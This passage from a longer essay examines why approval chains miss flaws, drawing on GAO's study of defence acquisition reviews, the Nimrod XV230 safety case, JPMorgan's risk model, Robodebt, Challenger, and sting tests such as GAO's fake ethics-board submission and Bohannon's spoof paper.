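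Reviewers may also see the plan too late. Aghion and Tirole mention that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they only become involved when it arrives in the post. They also consider a superior who can stop a project after it has started, but only by incurring a loss. She will intervene only when the gain is larger than that loss.

Suppose a flaw would do £1.5 million of damage. Correcting it costs £200,000 before the company signs the supplier's contract and £2 million afterwards. A reviewer who knows about the flaw and weighs only these sums will object before the signing but approve after it. If she foresees this, she has little reason to look for flaws of that size once the contract is signed. Evidence that reviewers object to similar plans equally often before and after the commitment would count against this explanation. Aghion and Tirole add, without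 working it out formally, that a team may deliberately submit a plan late if its superior would dislike it, so lateness can be a reason to examine a plan more closely.

Finally, an applicant may choose and pay the reviewer, who then risks losing the next contract by objecting. If this risk influences reviewers, they should report more faults when somebody else pays them. Researchers tested this prediction in a field experiment in India.

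### Weapons programmes: 49 requirements and 56 offices

The US Department of Defense has had one of the longer approval chains on record. In *Acquisition Reform* (2015), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) studied this chain at the request of Congress. A large weapons programme must pass a formal decision, called a milestone, before it moves to its next phase. GAO focused on Milestone B, where a programme enters engineering development, and Milestone C, where it enters production.

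GAO sent questionnaires to the managers of programmes that had passed one of these milestones since 2010, and 24 replied. Another 40 replies came from more senior officials and from offices under the Secretary of Defense. GAO also collected timings from 15 programmes in a separate survey and examined four programmes in detail. Its samples were not random, and it warned that the results cannot represent all major programmes.

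| What GAO examined | What it found |
|---|---|
| Information a programme had to document | Up to 49 requirements |
| Time to complete the documents, including reviews | Over 2 years on average |
| Programme staff's work on them | 5,600 staff days on average |
| Levels of review | Up to 8 |
| Offices that could review one Air Force acquisition strategy | 56, some of them more than once |
| Requirements that officials valued | 24 high, 20 moderate, 5 less than moderate |
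| Value that reviews added, according to programme managers | High for 10% of documents, moderate for 61%, less than moderate for 29% |

The 5,600 staff days amount to more than twenty years' work for one person, and they don't include the time of reviewers above the programme office, which the programmes had no way of knowing. Review took about half the elapsed time for each requirement. The levels generally worked one after another, so each could raise new questions after the level below had approved a document. Programmes also gave briefings, an average of 55 each among the nine that supplied figures.

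Some of the details fit the explanations above. The official in charge of systems engineering issued guidance calling for a short plan with limited, specific information, but one Navy programme's plan grew from 100 pages to 243 during review because staff kept asking for additions. At two minutes a page, the longer version takes about eight hours to read. Programme officials complained that nobody held these staff accountable for the effects of their requests. A reviewer in that position risks little by asking for another page and might be blamed for leaving something out, though the staff may also have thought the additions necessary.

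Getting a requirement waived was difficult too. The managers of an upgrade to the F-22 fighter asked for waivers for 17 requirements and received 2. Other programme officials told GAO that it was often easier to write an unnecessary document than to get permission to skip it.

None of this shows that the reviewers were checking only the form. Staff who added 143 pages to a plan had presumably read some of it, and programme officials complained of conflicting comments. For one document, which assessed whether a programme's technologies were mature enough, an office under the Secretary of Defense made its own independent assessment. The system that a 2011 Defense Department study described as "checkers checking checkers" therefore included some substantive review.

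The ratings of value also do not measure how many flaws the reviews caught, because GAO asked for opinions and did not plant errors or count the mistakes that each level corrected. Programme managers are not ideal judges, since they bear the delay and may not welcome the objections. A manager could easily give a low rating to a review that stopped a favourite but unworkable design. More senior officials gave similar answers, which makes resentment a less likely explanation, but they could not know what would have happened without the reviews. Even accurate ratings could mislead, because a review that changes nothing in 90 per cent of documents may still be worthwhile if it finds a fatal design error in one of the rest.

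GAO also argued that costs and schedules had not significantly improved as oversight increased over the years. This is more worrying for defenders of the chain, but it has the same gap, because programmes might have done worse with less oversight. GAO itself suggested that the root cause could be the incentives to start programmes with too little knowledge, money or time.

The comparisons with faster systems are only suggestive, for the same reason. Some classified programmes completed the milestone process in about two months with far fewer levels, but they also had highly experienced staff, so the number of levels was not the only difference. The Defense Department accepted GAO's recommendation to look for reviews and documents it could eliminate. By 2019, GAO found that authority over many programmes had moved from the Office of the Secretary of Defense to the military departments, so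 the 2015 chain no longer applies to all of them.

### What completeness checks are good for

Paperwork can accumulate in response to real problems. The Defense Department's first acquisition policy, in 1971, was seven pages long. Later requirements covered areas such as cost estimates, logistics, design reviews and the maturity of technology, and GAO accepted that all of these had badly needed improvement. Executives at the companies GAO visited said that firms also often respond to a failure by adding a layer of review, but they thought this rarely solved the underlying problem.

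A required document can expose an omission that nobody would otherwise notice. If the hospital's approval form had a line for "groups of patients left out of the test", the supplier would have had to mention the kidney patients, leave the line blank or write something false. A clerk with no medical training can spot a blank. This helps only with omissions that the form's designer thought of, but designers can add a question after each failure, and every later applicant then has to answer it.

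Standard documents also make cases easier to compare. When every file has the same table, a reviewer can notice that one supplier tested 400 patients and another 4,000, or that a team has reported no problems for three years in a row. This would take much longer if each team described its tests in its own way. Completeness checks also save experts' time, as they do at the FDA. A senior acquisition official and some others in the Office of the Secretary of Defense told GAO that staff reviews helped by making sure documents were sufficient before executives looked at them.

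The record also matters after approval. An auditor can redo an analysis only if the organisation kept it, and an investigator can show that a reviewer ignored a warning only if someone wrote the warning down. A file can protect a careless manager by making a decision look prudent, but it may also contain evidence against that manager.

Power, the best-known critic of excessive auditing, has defended checks like these. He wrote in The Independent that audits, "often very demanding ones", are needed because government and business tend towards fraud and waste without strict outside oversight. He objected to a narrow idea of audit that displaces other kinds of accountability, including face-to-face ones.

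But a completeness check does not require eight levels. The companies that GAO visited, including Boeing, Honda and the engine maker Cummins, prepared many of the same kinds of documents as the Defense Department. At several of them, managers with the relevant expertise approved most of these documents within the project team. Senior executives received evidence that the right person had approved each one, which is a completeness check. The only document they reviewed themselves was a summary of the business case. They also met the project teams regularly between decisions, so they did not have to learn about the project from the file. The process usually took between a few weeks and a few months. GAO cautioned that these firms often make simpler products and that their managers lose money when a project fails. The managers therefore have a reason to raise problems early that may not apply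 to defence officials.

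## Official inquiries into approvals that went wrong

GAO did not find out what any particular reviewer had read. Investigators can often find this out after a disaster by questioning the people who signed and going through their papers.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft (serial number XV230) caught fire over Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in mid-air. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the fuselage had no automatic system for putting it out. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode. All 14 people on board died.

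The Defence Secretary asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and he produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and caught fire on a duct carrying very hot air. The aircraft's manufacturers had created the danger in three steps, by fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

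According to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* from the Military Aviation Authority, Britain's regulator of military flying, it is at least as likely as not that no part of the Nimrod aircraft XV230 failed. On that account, the valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it both worked as designed, so routine maintenance would not have removed the danger. Someone had to notice that fuel could reach the duct, and a safety case is meant to find such hazards.

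The Nimrod had a recent safety case. BAE Systems, by then the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team was responsible for the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

BAE had to identify the aircraft's hazards, assess each one and say how to control it. It left 40 per cent of them "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. These included Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, which was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job. The Review found that BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. Haddon-Cave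 (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task and had never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit it. The team did not read BAE's reports carefully before signing them off. When it later dealt with the hazards BAE had left open, it classed H73 as "Tolerable".

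QinetiQ sent someone to the critical handover meeting without an adequate briefing, then signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* lists the people Haddon-Cave criticised, including QinetiQ's task manager, who either signed off reports he had not read or approved others doing so.

QinetiQ's signature is probably one of the clearest cases of reviewers checking paperwork but not substance, and even the paperwork check may have been inadequate, because the documents were incomplete. Someone with no knowledge of aircraft could have counted the hazards marked "Open" and sent the file back.

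An approval chain can fail in more than one way, even within a single team. At the handover, the project team accepted the reports much as QinetiQ did. But when it later put H73 in a category, it judged the actual hazard wrongly and so missed a flaw.

### Would reading the reports have been enough?

A careful reader would have learned that BAE had not finished. Learning that H73 could destroy the aircraft would have been harder, because the safety case contained false reassurances. The Military Aviation Authority's manual describes several of them:

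| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only during engine start | Crews used it routinely throughout flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
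| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

The first line might well have reassured someone reading at a desk. Anyone who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected the second or third, but BAE and the project team had not involved the staff at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based. Most of those staff did not know the safety case existed, and they would have struggled to consult it anyway, since the full version was available only from one computer terminal at a BAE site.

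In *Normalisation of deviance* (London Review of Books), the bacteriologist Hugh Pennington finds the same pattern in the Nimrod safety case and the food-safety plan of a butcher whose meat caused an outbreak of food poisoning. The butcher's plan gave a physically impossible cooling speed for meat and omitted the bought-in products that caused the outbreak. Inspectors visited the shop but missed both problems. They could have caught the false cooling speed with a thermometer, but they could not have learned how the butcher handled his meat from the plan alone.

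The three organisations also all assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and that the safety case only had to document this. This was a common-cause failure, so adding a fourth organisation with the same belief would probably have done little to improve the review.

### Cuts, and when the decline began

Haddon-Cave named individuals, but he also blamed the conditions in which they worked. Chapter 13 of his report, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes a ministry absorbed in saving money after the Strategic Defence Review of 1998. Its logistics organisation had to cut costs by 20 per cent in five years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, a commentary by a former specialist at Britain's safety regulator, reports more than 900 cost-saving initiatives there.

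Meanwhile the ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, let full airworthiness audits lapse and removed a tier of senior officers from the chain of responsibility above the Nimrod team. The team's leader said this left him feeling "abandoned". He also had to support operations in Iraq and Afghanistan and keep the old aircraft flying past its planned retirement. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the leader's failures but did not excuse them.

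Cuts inside the ministry explain the project team's conduct better than that of its contractors. They do not account for a QinetiQ employee signing reports without reading them. Nor does money from BAE, since QinetiQ's customer was the ministry. The belief that the aircraft was safe anyway could explain the conduct of all three organisations, although the evidence for this would be stronger if investigators had also found a team that doubted the aircraft's safety and read its reports properly.

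An unsigned web page, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, argues that Haddon-Cave dated the decline about ten years too late. It traces the decline to a policy that the RAF developed in 1987 and issued in January 1988, and accuses Haddon-Cave of disregarding audits and reports that showed the policy's effects. A companion page, *Airworthiness delegation*, disputes his description of the early to mid-1990s as a golden period for airworthiness.

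The writer mentions the audits without quoting them, so the claim about the 1988 policy is hard to judge. But Haddon-Cave's own evidence suggests that the trouble started before the cuts he emphasised. In July 1998, an airworthiness review team warned that the Nimrod force had too few people and was losing experience. The team added that surveys over the previous two years had found the same thing. The ministry could not have caused those problems with savings it had yet to make. (It dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".)

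The date affects who deserves the blame. The critic points out that the team leader should have inherited a safety case that his predecessors had kept up to date. Instead he had to commission one, so he did more than they had, but Haddon-Cave named him as one of the ten people.

### "Risk Cases" and the later guidance

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", because he thought people who set out to write a safety case tend to argue that the equipment is safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be. He also wanted the armed services and their regulator to write the cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. These changes address the false statements about the duct more directly than adding another reviewer would have.

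He also wanted the documents to be short. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing systems so that they are easier to certify, gives a good reason for this. No evaluator has the resources to find every flaw in a very complex safety argument, and the Nimrod's safety argument drew attention away from the simple requirement to keep fuel away from anything outside the engines that could ignite it. A reviewer with a one-page case built around that requirement would have had an obvious question to ask about the duct.

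The government accepted almost all of the 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010, and the authority issued its rules the following year. However, the new name for safety cases did not last, and the authority's manual still uses the old one.

The manual also reports that the authority's audits found safety cases poorly defined and therefore poorly understood, especially while the ministry was buying new equipment. Too often they contained evidence but no argument connecting it to the claim that the aircraft was safe. Without comparable audits from before 2010, these findings do not show that the reforms failed. But the problem evidently persisted despite a strong regulator and a notorious example.

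Haddon-Cave complained that audits of safety cases tended to examine how they were produced rather than their substance. He quoted a former railway inspector who had told an earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. The manual now states that a safety case needs someone with the skill to challenge it as well as someone who can write it.

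### JPMorgan's risk model

Approvals of AI systems more closely resemble two cases in which the reviewers had to judge a calculation. In 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. Newspapers called this the "London Whale", after a trader in London who had taken enormous positions. The bank's own investigators published the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* in January 2013.

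In January 2012, the office exceeded its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose on a bad day. The office's new model, already under review, produced an estimate about half as large. The bank approved the model at the end of the month.

| Stage | What the reviewers saw | What they did | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Review Group, on the method | The method, and test results that the office itself had supplied | Did not compare the new model's results with the old model's | Missed flaw |
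| Model Review Group, on the operation | Staff copying data by hand between spreadsheets | Noted that this was prone to error, but approved the model with a plan to automate it | Nearest to an override, by the reviewers themselves |
| The office's own risk managers | A model that others had built and approved | Took too passive a part in its approval and monitoring | Nearest to form-only review |

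The automation never happened, and one of the spreadsheets contained an error. It calculated how much a rate had changed by dividing the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet would give 10/210, or 4.8 per cent, instead of 10/105, or 9.5 per cent. The task force thought this probably halved the model's measure of volatility and so lowered the value at risk.

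A reviewer who looked at the formula could have found the error by redoing one line with a calculator. The group had also decided that it did not need to compare the two models, because the new one was more sophisticated and so presumably more accurate. A comparison was surely warranted, since the new model halved the apparent risk just as its owners had breached their limit.

Still, the group did examine the method and notice the weakness in the spreadsheets, so this was not mainly a case of reviewers checking only the paperwork. The task force found that the investment office had pressed for a quick approval, and saw some evidence that the group had hurried as a result. The task force was part of the bank it was investigating, and may have found it easier to criticise a technical group than the bank's most senior executives. The losses came from the trades, which the model only made look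 less dangerous, and managers might not have cut the positions even if they had seen the right number.

### Robodebt

From 2015, the Australian government used tax records to look for welfare overpayments. Its scheme, which became known as Robodebt, spread a person's annual income evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 between July and December, then stopped work and correctly claimed benefits until June. The calculation would show A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 when the student earned nothing, and the government could demand money back.

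The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so average earnings could not by themselves prove a debt. The government conceded this in court in 2019 and later agreed to refund or cancel more than A$1.7 billion of debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which published its *Report* in 2023, traced how the plan had passed through government.

| Stage | What the reviewers saw | What happened | Route |
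|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Social Services, late 2014 | A proposal that relied on averaging | Its lawyers advised that averaging might not comply with the law | None: the review found the flaw |
| Minister for Social Services, February 2015 | A briefing that said the plan would need a change in the law | He supported further work on the proposal | None yet |
| Cabinet committee, March 2015 | A proposal that did not mention averaging and said that no new law was necessary | The plan went into the budget | Override, without the committee's knowledge |
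| Department of Social Services, 2018 | A law firm's draft opinion that averaging was unlawful | The department left the opinion in draft, and the scheme continued | Override |

The Commission found that the minister, future prime minister Scott Morrison, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice about the law had changed. Morrison rejected the finding.

"Override" describes the outcome better than it describes what the committee did, because the objection was no longer in the paper when it reached the members. Even reading every word of the proposal would not have revealed it. They would have needed to ask for the legal advice itself, the kind of hard information that Aghion and Tirole thought an uninformed superior should demand. In any approval chain whose members see only the latest version of the file, whoever writes the summary for later reviewers can remove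 what earlier ones found. BAE had a similar advantage at the Nimrod handover.

### Challenger: an argument about substance

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, by contrast, engineers objected directly to managers who could have acted on their concerns. The shuttle broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals called O-rings failed to contain the hot gas in one of its booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued in a teleconference with NASA that cold would stiffen the seals. The company recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest launch so far, and the forecast was far colder.

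NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center disputed Thiokol's recommendation against launching Challenger. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They returned and said the launch could go ahead. The senior NASA officials with the final say never heard that the engineers had objected.

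The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry that reported in 1986, concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position on launching Challenger at Marshall's urging, and against the views of their own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Under the classification used here, that would be an override.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that the managers had followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Earlier flights had returned with damaged O-rings. Each time, engineers analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, and their judgement passed formal review, until damage that the design did not allow for came to seem normal. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance", a phrase Haddon-Cave later applied to the Nimrod's fuel leaks.

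According to Vaughan, NASA's culture required numbers by the time of the teleconference, and the engineers did not have good ones. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers most worried about the cold, told the Rogers Commission that he had been unable to quantify his concern. Gas had also leaked past the seals on a launch at 75 degrees, which weakened his case.

The two accounts disagree mainly about what the managers believed. If they accepted that the cold was dangerous and launched anyway, the decision was an override, and giving the engineers a veto might have prevented it. If they believed the argument was too weak, the decision was closer to a missed flaw, and NASA needed a rule that unresolved doubt was enough to stop a launch. The remark about hats supports the Commission's account, and the long record of earlier reviews supports Vaughan's. Both could be partly right, since people under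 pressure from a customer may find it easier to believe that an objection is weak. Neither account supports the idea that reviewers checked only the paperwork, because the participants spent hours arguing about the seals.

The Rogers Commission noted that, before the Challenger launch, managers had compared the temperatures only of earlier launches on which the O-rings were damaged, and these showed no clear pattern. Including the undamaged launches would have revealed a link between cold and damage, because the O-rings had been damaged on all four launches below 65 degrees but on only three of the twenty warmer ones.

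### Why inquiries cannot give a failure rate

Inquiries start from failures, so their findings alone can't show whether a disaster is more likely when reviewers don't read the documents. Suppose there are 1,000 safety cases, ten of them precede a disaster, and inquiries find that in eight of the ten no reviewer had read the document. If reviewers also failed to read 80 per cent of the other 990, a disaster followed 1 per cent of both the read and the unread cases, so reading made no difference. If they failed to read only 10 per cent of the others, a disaster followed 7.5 per cent of the unread cases and 0.2 per cent of the read ones.

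In his Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave described a dozen shortcomings as common among military safety cases, including audits that ignored substance. Most of those safety cases were for equipment that did not explode, which suggests that poor review may often be followed by no accident. The lack of explosions doesn't show that the shortcomings are harmless, because a bad safety case does no damage if the aircraft is sound. *Ethical Assurance* (2021), which proposes a version of safety cases for data-driven technologies, reports that sceptics cite the Nimrod as an argument against safety cases altogether, but that the evidence on whether safety cases improve safety is inconclusive.

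Hindsight is another difficulty for inquiries. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the treatment in cases where a patient was harmed. Some read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent, although the treatment was the same. The share who considered the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was described as permanent.

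Haddon-Cave assessed H73 knowing that 14 people had died in the way it described, whereas for the project team it was one of many hazards that BAE had left open. His judgement that "Tolerable" was plainly the wrong category may be correct, but hindsight can distort such judgements. The team leader told the inquest that the Nimrod would not have passed as safe if they had known then what they knew now, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. The finding that QinetiQ signed reports without reading them is much less vulnerable to hindsight, because it would be equally true if the aircraft had landed safely.

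Haddon-Cave's claim that a proper safety case would have prevented the accident falls somewhere in between. A competent analyst would have had good reason to worry about fuel near a very hot duct, but would also have had to persuade the ministry to modify or ground an aircraft it needed for two wars. No inquiry can determine whether the analyst would have succeeded.

Investigators also differ in what they can compel people to disclose. The Robodebt inquiry had the legal powers of a royal commission. Pennington noted that Haddon-Cave had no statutory powers and worked from offices in the Ministry of Defence with some staff on loan. Inquiries do not always agree about basic facts either. Haddon-Cave and the coroner disagreed about where the Nimrod's fuel had come from, and BAE said that the cause "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ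 Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*).

Successful reviews leave much less evidence. In September 2010, ministry staff checking BAE's safety case for the Nimrod's planned successor found a hot-air pipe close to an uninsulated fuel line, according to a press report copied into another forum thread, *Nimrod MRA.4*. If the report is accurate, reviewers who tested the substance caught, before the new aircraft entered service, almost the same flaw that had destroyed XV230.

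## Tests in which reviewers were sent deliberately flawed submissions

An organisation can find out how often its reviewers miss flaws by planting some. Suppose its reviewers approved 190 of last year's 200 plans. Nobody can say how many of the 190 were flawed. But if the organisation submits ten faulty plans and the reviewers stop three, they caught 30 per cent, at least of faults like those. The tester also decides what counts as a flaw before seeing the result, so hindsight has less influence than in an inquiry. Some organisations plant flaws routinely to keep reviewers alert, but the auditors, journalists and researchers who ran the tests below mainly wanted to find out how well the reviewing worked.

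### A made-up device and three ethics boards

An American company needs approval from an ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB), before it tests a new medical device on people. The board must judge whether the risks to participants are reasonable. Many boards belong to universities, but some are independent businesses.

Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* how GAO's undercover investigators had tested three of the independent boards. They invented a company whose only premises were a mailbox, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device resembled several of the FDA's published examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The investigators wrote a deliberately vague trial plan using information from the internet, and forged a CV and a medical licence for the researcher. One board approved the plan. GAO did not name the boards, but ProPublica,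 an investigative news organisation, identified that one as Coast IRB.

| Board | What it asked for | Decision | What its people thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast IRB | A consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand | Unanimous approval | The device was "probably very safe" |
| Board 2 | Results of the animal tests that the plan mentioned | No approval | The manager feared infection, perhaps sepsis |
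| Board 3 | The researcher's diagram for recording incisions, and details of when and where the testing would happen | Unanimous rejection | The plan had no evidence that the device was safe to implant |

Coast's full board had considered the plan. According to its minutes, it accepted the company's false statement that the FDA had already cleared the device, and concluded that no further risk assessment was necessary. A search of the FDA's public database would have shown no such clearance. Coast also never saw the animal studies, which did not exist. Its members formed an opinion about safety, but they based it on claims that nobody had verified, which is very close to reviewing only the paperwork.

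Coast's website advertised fast reviews and a "triple check" for quality. Kutz does not explain what the three checks were, but if they all relied on the same false sentence about the FDA, all three would have failed.

The two refusals show that a competent board could see the problem from the file. Boards 2 and 3 also dealt with the company only by email and had no inside information. They noticed what the plan left out and asked for it, and the investigators gave up because they lacked the expertise to invent convincing answers. The animal results the boards requested were hard information, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, which the fake company did not have.

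But even these boards, which tested the claims about the device, accepted the researcher's identity and did not question the forged CV or licence.

The refusals might not have protected any patients either, because a company needs only one board's approval. This makes the boards a polyarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's terms, and adding boards makes a bad plan more likely to get through. If each board would independently approve a bad plan a third of the time, a company that applies to three has a 70 per cent chance of at least one approval.

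### The approval that came before the boards

GAO's imaginary company already had one federal approval when it approached the boards. Organisations that want federal money for research on people must first file an "assurance" with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), promising to follow the ethical rules and naming the board that will review their work. The investigators named a board they had also made up. HHS approved the assurance and listed the company in its online directory.

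HHS officials told GAO that they checked whether applicants had supplied all the necessary information and met minimum standards, but not whether the information was true. Three employees handled about 600 assurances and board registrations a month, or roughly ten per person per working day. The law required the department to consider whether the named board was adequate. The director of the office responsible said doing so would take more staff, although officials added that even with the staff they would not think further checks worthwhile.

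The HHS officials believed that anyone who lied on the form would probably be caught later, when applying for the money. But representatives of one of the boards that rejected the plan said that the assurance number on the company's website, which indicated HHS approval, had given it credibility. The HHS check could have been worse than no check at all, because it could have made the next reviewer less suspicious.

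GAO's investigators also advertised their fake ethics board, promising "Fast Approval!". A real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to an ongoing trial involving invasive surgery, and five other companies enquired. GAO told the company that it could not help, and it destroyed the documents.

### The fruit net

Dutch journalists ran a similar test on the companies that certify medical devices in Europe. It became widely known in 2018 through the Implant Files, an international investigation into medical implants. In the European Union, the manufacturer of a riskier device needs a certificate from one of these companies, called a notified body, which it chooses and pays. The journalists presented the netting from a bag of mandarins as a surgical mesh for supporting women's pelvic organs and approached notified bodies with a file describing it.

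The journalists reported encouraging responses, which suggested that a product with such a file could obtain approval. But no notified body issued a certificate, so the fruit netting was never approved in Europe. The test is evidence that certifiers were willing to take the product forward based on its paperwork. It cannot show whether a full assessment would have exposed the netting, because the process never reached that stage.

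### A hopeless paper and 304 journals

The journalist John Bohannon continued his test until journals made final decisions. For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, which Science published in 2013, he wrote a paper claiming that a chemical from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells. The paper claimed that larger doses had larger effects, but its graph showed no such pattern. The treated cells had also been exposed to a lot of alcohol and the comparison cells had not, so the alcohol might have slowed the growth.

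A reporter for *Science* sent versions of a spoof research paper to 304 open-access journals. Hawkes (2013) explains in *Spoof research paper is accepted by 157 journals* that these journals charge authors instead of readers. The paper's invented authors included Ocorrafoo Cobange of the Wassee Institute of Medicine. By the time *Science* went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Of the other 49, 29 seemed to have abandoned websites and 20 were still considering the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013).

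Bohannon saw signs of peer review at only 106 of the 255 journals that reached a decision, and about 70 per cent of those 106 accepted the paper. Most of the reviews dealt only with layout, formatting and language. Reviewers raised a scientific problem in 36 cases, and the editors accepted 16 of those papers anyway. From these figures it is possible to work out roughly how the 157 acceptances came about:

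| What happened before acceptance | Journals | Route |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of any review | About 83 | Bypass |
| Reviews that raised no scientific problem | About 58 | Mostly form-only review, perhaps with some missed flaws |
| Reviews that raised a scientific problem | 16 | Override |

More than half of the acceptances are therefore weak evidence of how well reviewers read, because those submissions may have had no reviewers. An editor could have read the paper without leaving a trace, but an editor who read it properly should have rejected it.

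The overall acceptance rate of 62 per cent is also a poor guide to journals in general. Nearly half of Bohannon's targets came from a list of publishers that the librarian Jeffrey Beall suspected of taking authors' money without doing real reviews. Of the publishers on that list that reached a decision, 82 per cent accepted the paper, compared with 45 per cent of those from a respectable directory of open-access journals. Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals, and he agreed that this was a limitation when Retraction Watch asked him. Still, 45 per cent is a bad acceptance rate for a paper whose own graph contradicted it, and these journals earned a fee only if they accepted it.

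### Reviewers who read the paper and missed the errors

Researchers at the British medical journal BMJ tested reviewers who were supposed to criticise the science and mostly did so. In 1998, Godlee and colleagues took a paper already accepted for publication, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the weaknesses each.

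Requiring reviewers to sign their reports did not make the reviews more thorough. The two groups that signed found 1.7 and 1.8 weaknesses on average, and the groups that did not sign found 1.9 to 2.1, a difference that could easily be chance. Hiding the authors' names made no significant difference to detection either, and the researchers found no detectable effect from telling reviewers that they were in a study.

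In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues tested whether training improves peer review. They inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials. About 600 BMJ reviewers agreed to take part, just under half of those the researchers had considered. After everyone had reviewed the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-taught package by post, and a control group got nothing. The reviewers received the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third about six months after that.

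| Average number of the nine major errors found | No training | Workshop | Self-taught package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

Training helped reviewers find up to one more error, but on the third paper the advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the reviewers' starting scores. Even the best group missed more than 60 per cent of the major errors. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, later pooled ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may help reviewers detect slightly more errors.

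*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) is a second analysis of the same trial that examined which errors reviewers found. In the first paper, they found an average of 2.58 of its nine errors, or 29 per cent. They most often caught biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments that can make the groups unequal from the start. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted it, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the others. Reviewers were particularly poor at spotting errors about the context of the study.

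At that rate, four independent reviewers would together miss about a quarter of the errors. Since reviewers tended to catch the same errors, four real reviewers would probably miss more.

The counts may make the reviewers look worse than they were. In a letter to Times Higher Education, someone who had reviewed a BMJ test paper with eight planted errors, probably Godlee's, recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editors wanted. A reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. Reviewers missed most of the errors in the first paper of the training trial, but 70 per cent of those who went on to do another review recommended rejection, as did 58 per cent of those who dropped out.

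However, if a reviewer has an independent 29 per cent chance of catching each major error, they would find at least one in a paper with nine such errors 95 per cent of the time. If the missing kidney patients are the only serious flaw in the hospital's test report, the same reviewer has a 29 per cent chance of finding it.

Reviewers also seem to look harder when they do not like the conclusion. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment in which Emerson and colleagues gave 210 reviewers at two surgical journals one of two versions of a trial report. The versions differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version where the treatment had failed, and gave its methods lower marks. People who have been waiting for a product launch might likewise read a reassuring safety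 report too generously.

Some of the reviewers in the training trial discovered that the test papers came from published articles. Schroter and colleagues report that a few searched harder after guessing that somebody had tampered with the papers, while others assumed that the papers must be good. Later reviewers in any approval chain risk making the same assumption, because they can see that others have already approved the plan.

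### What each test can tell us about approval chains

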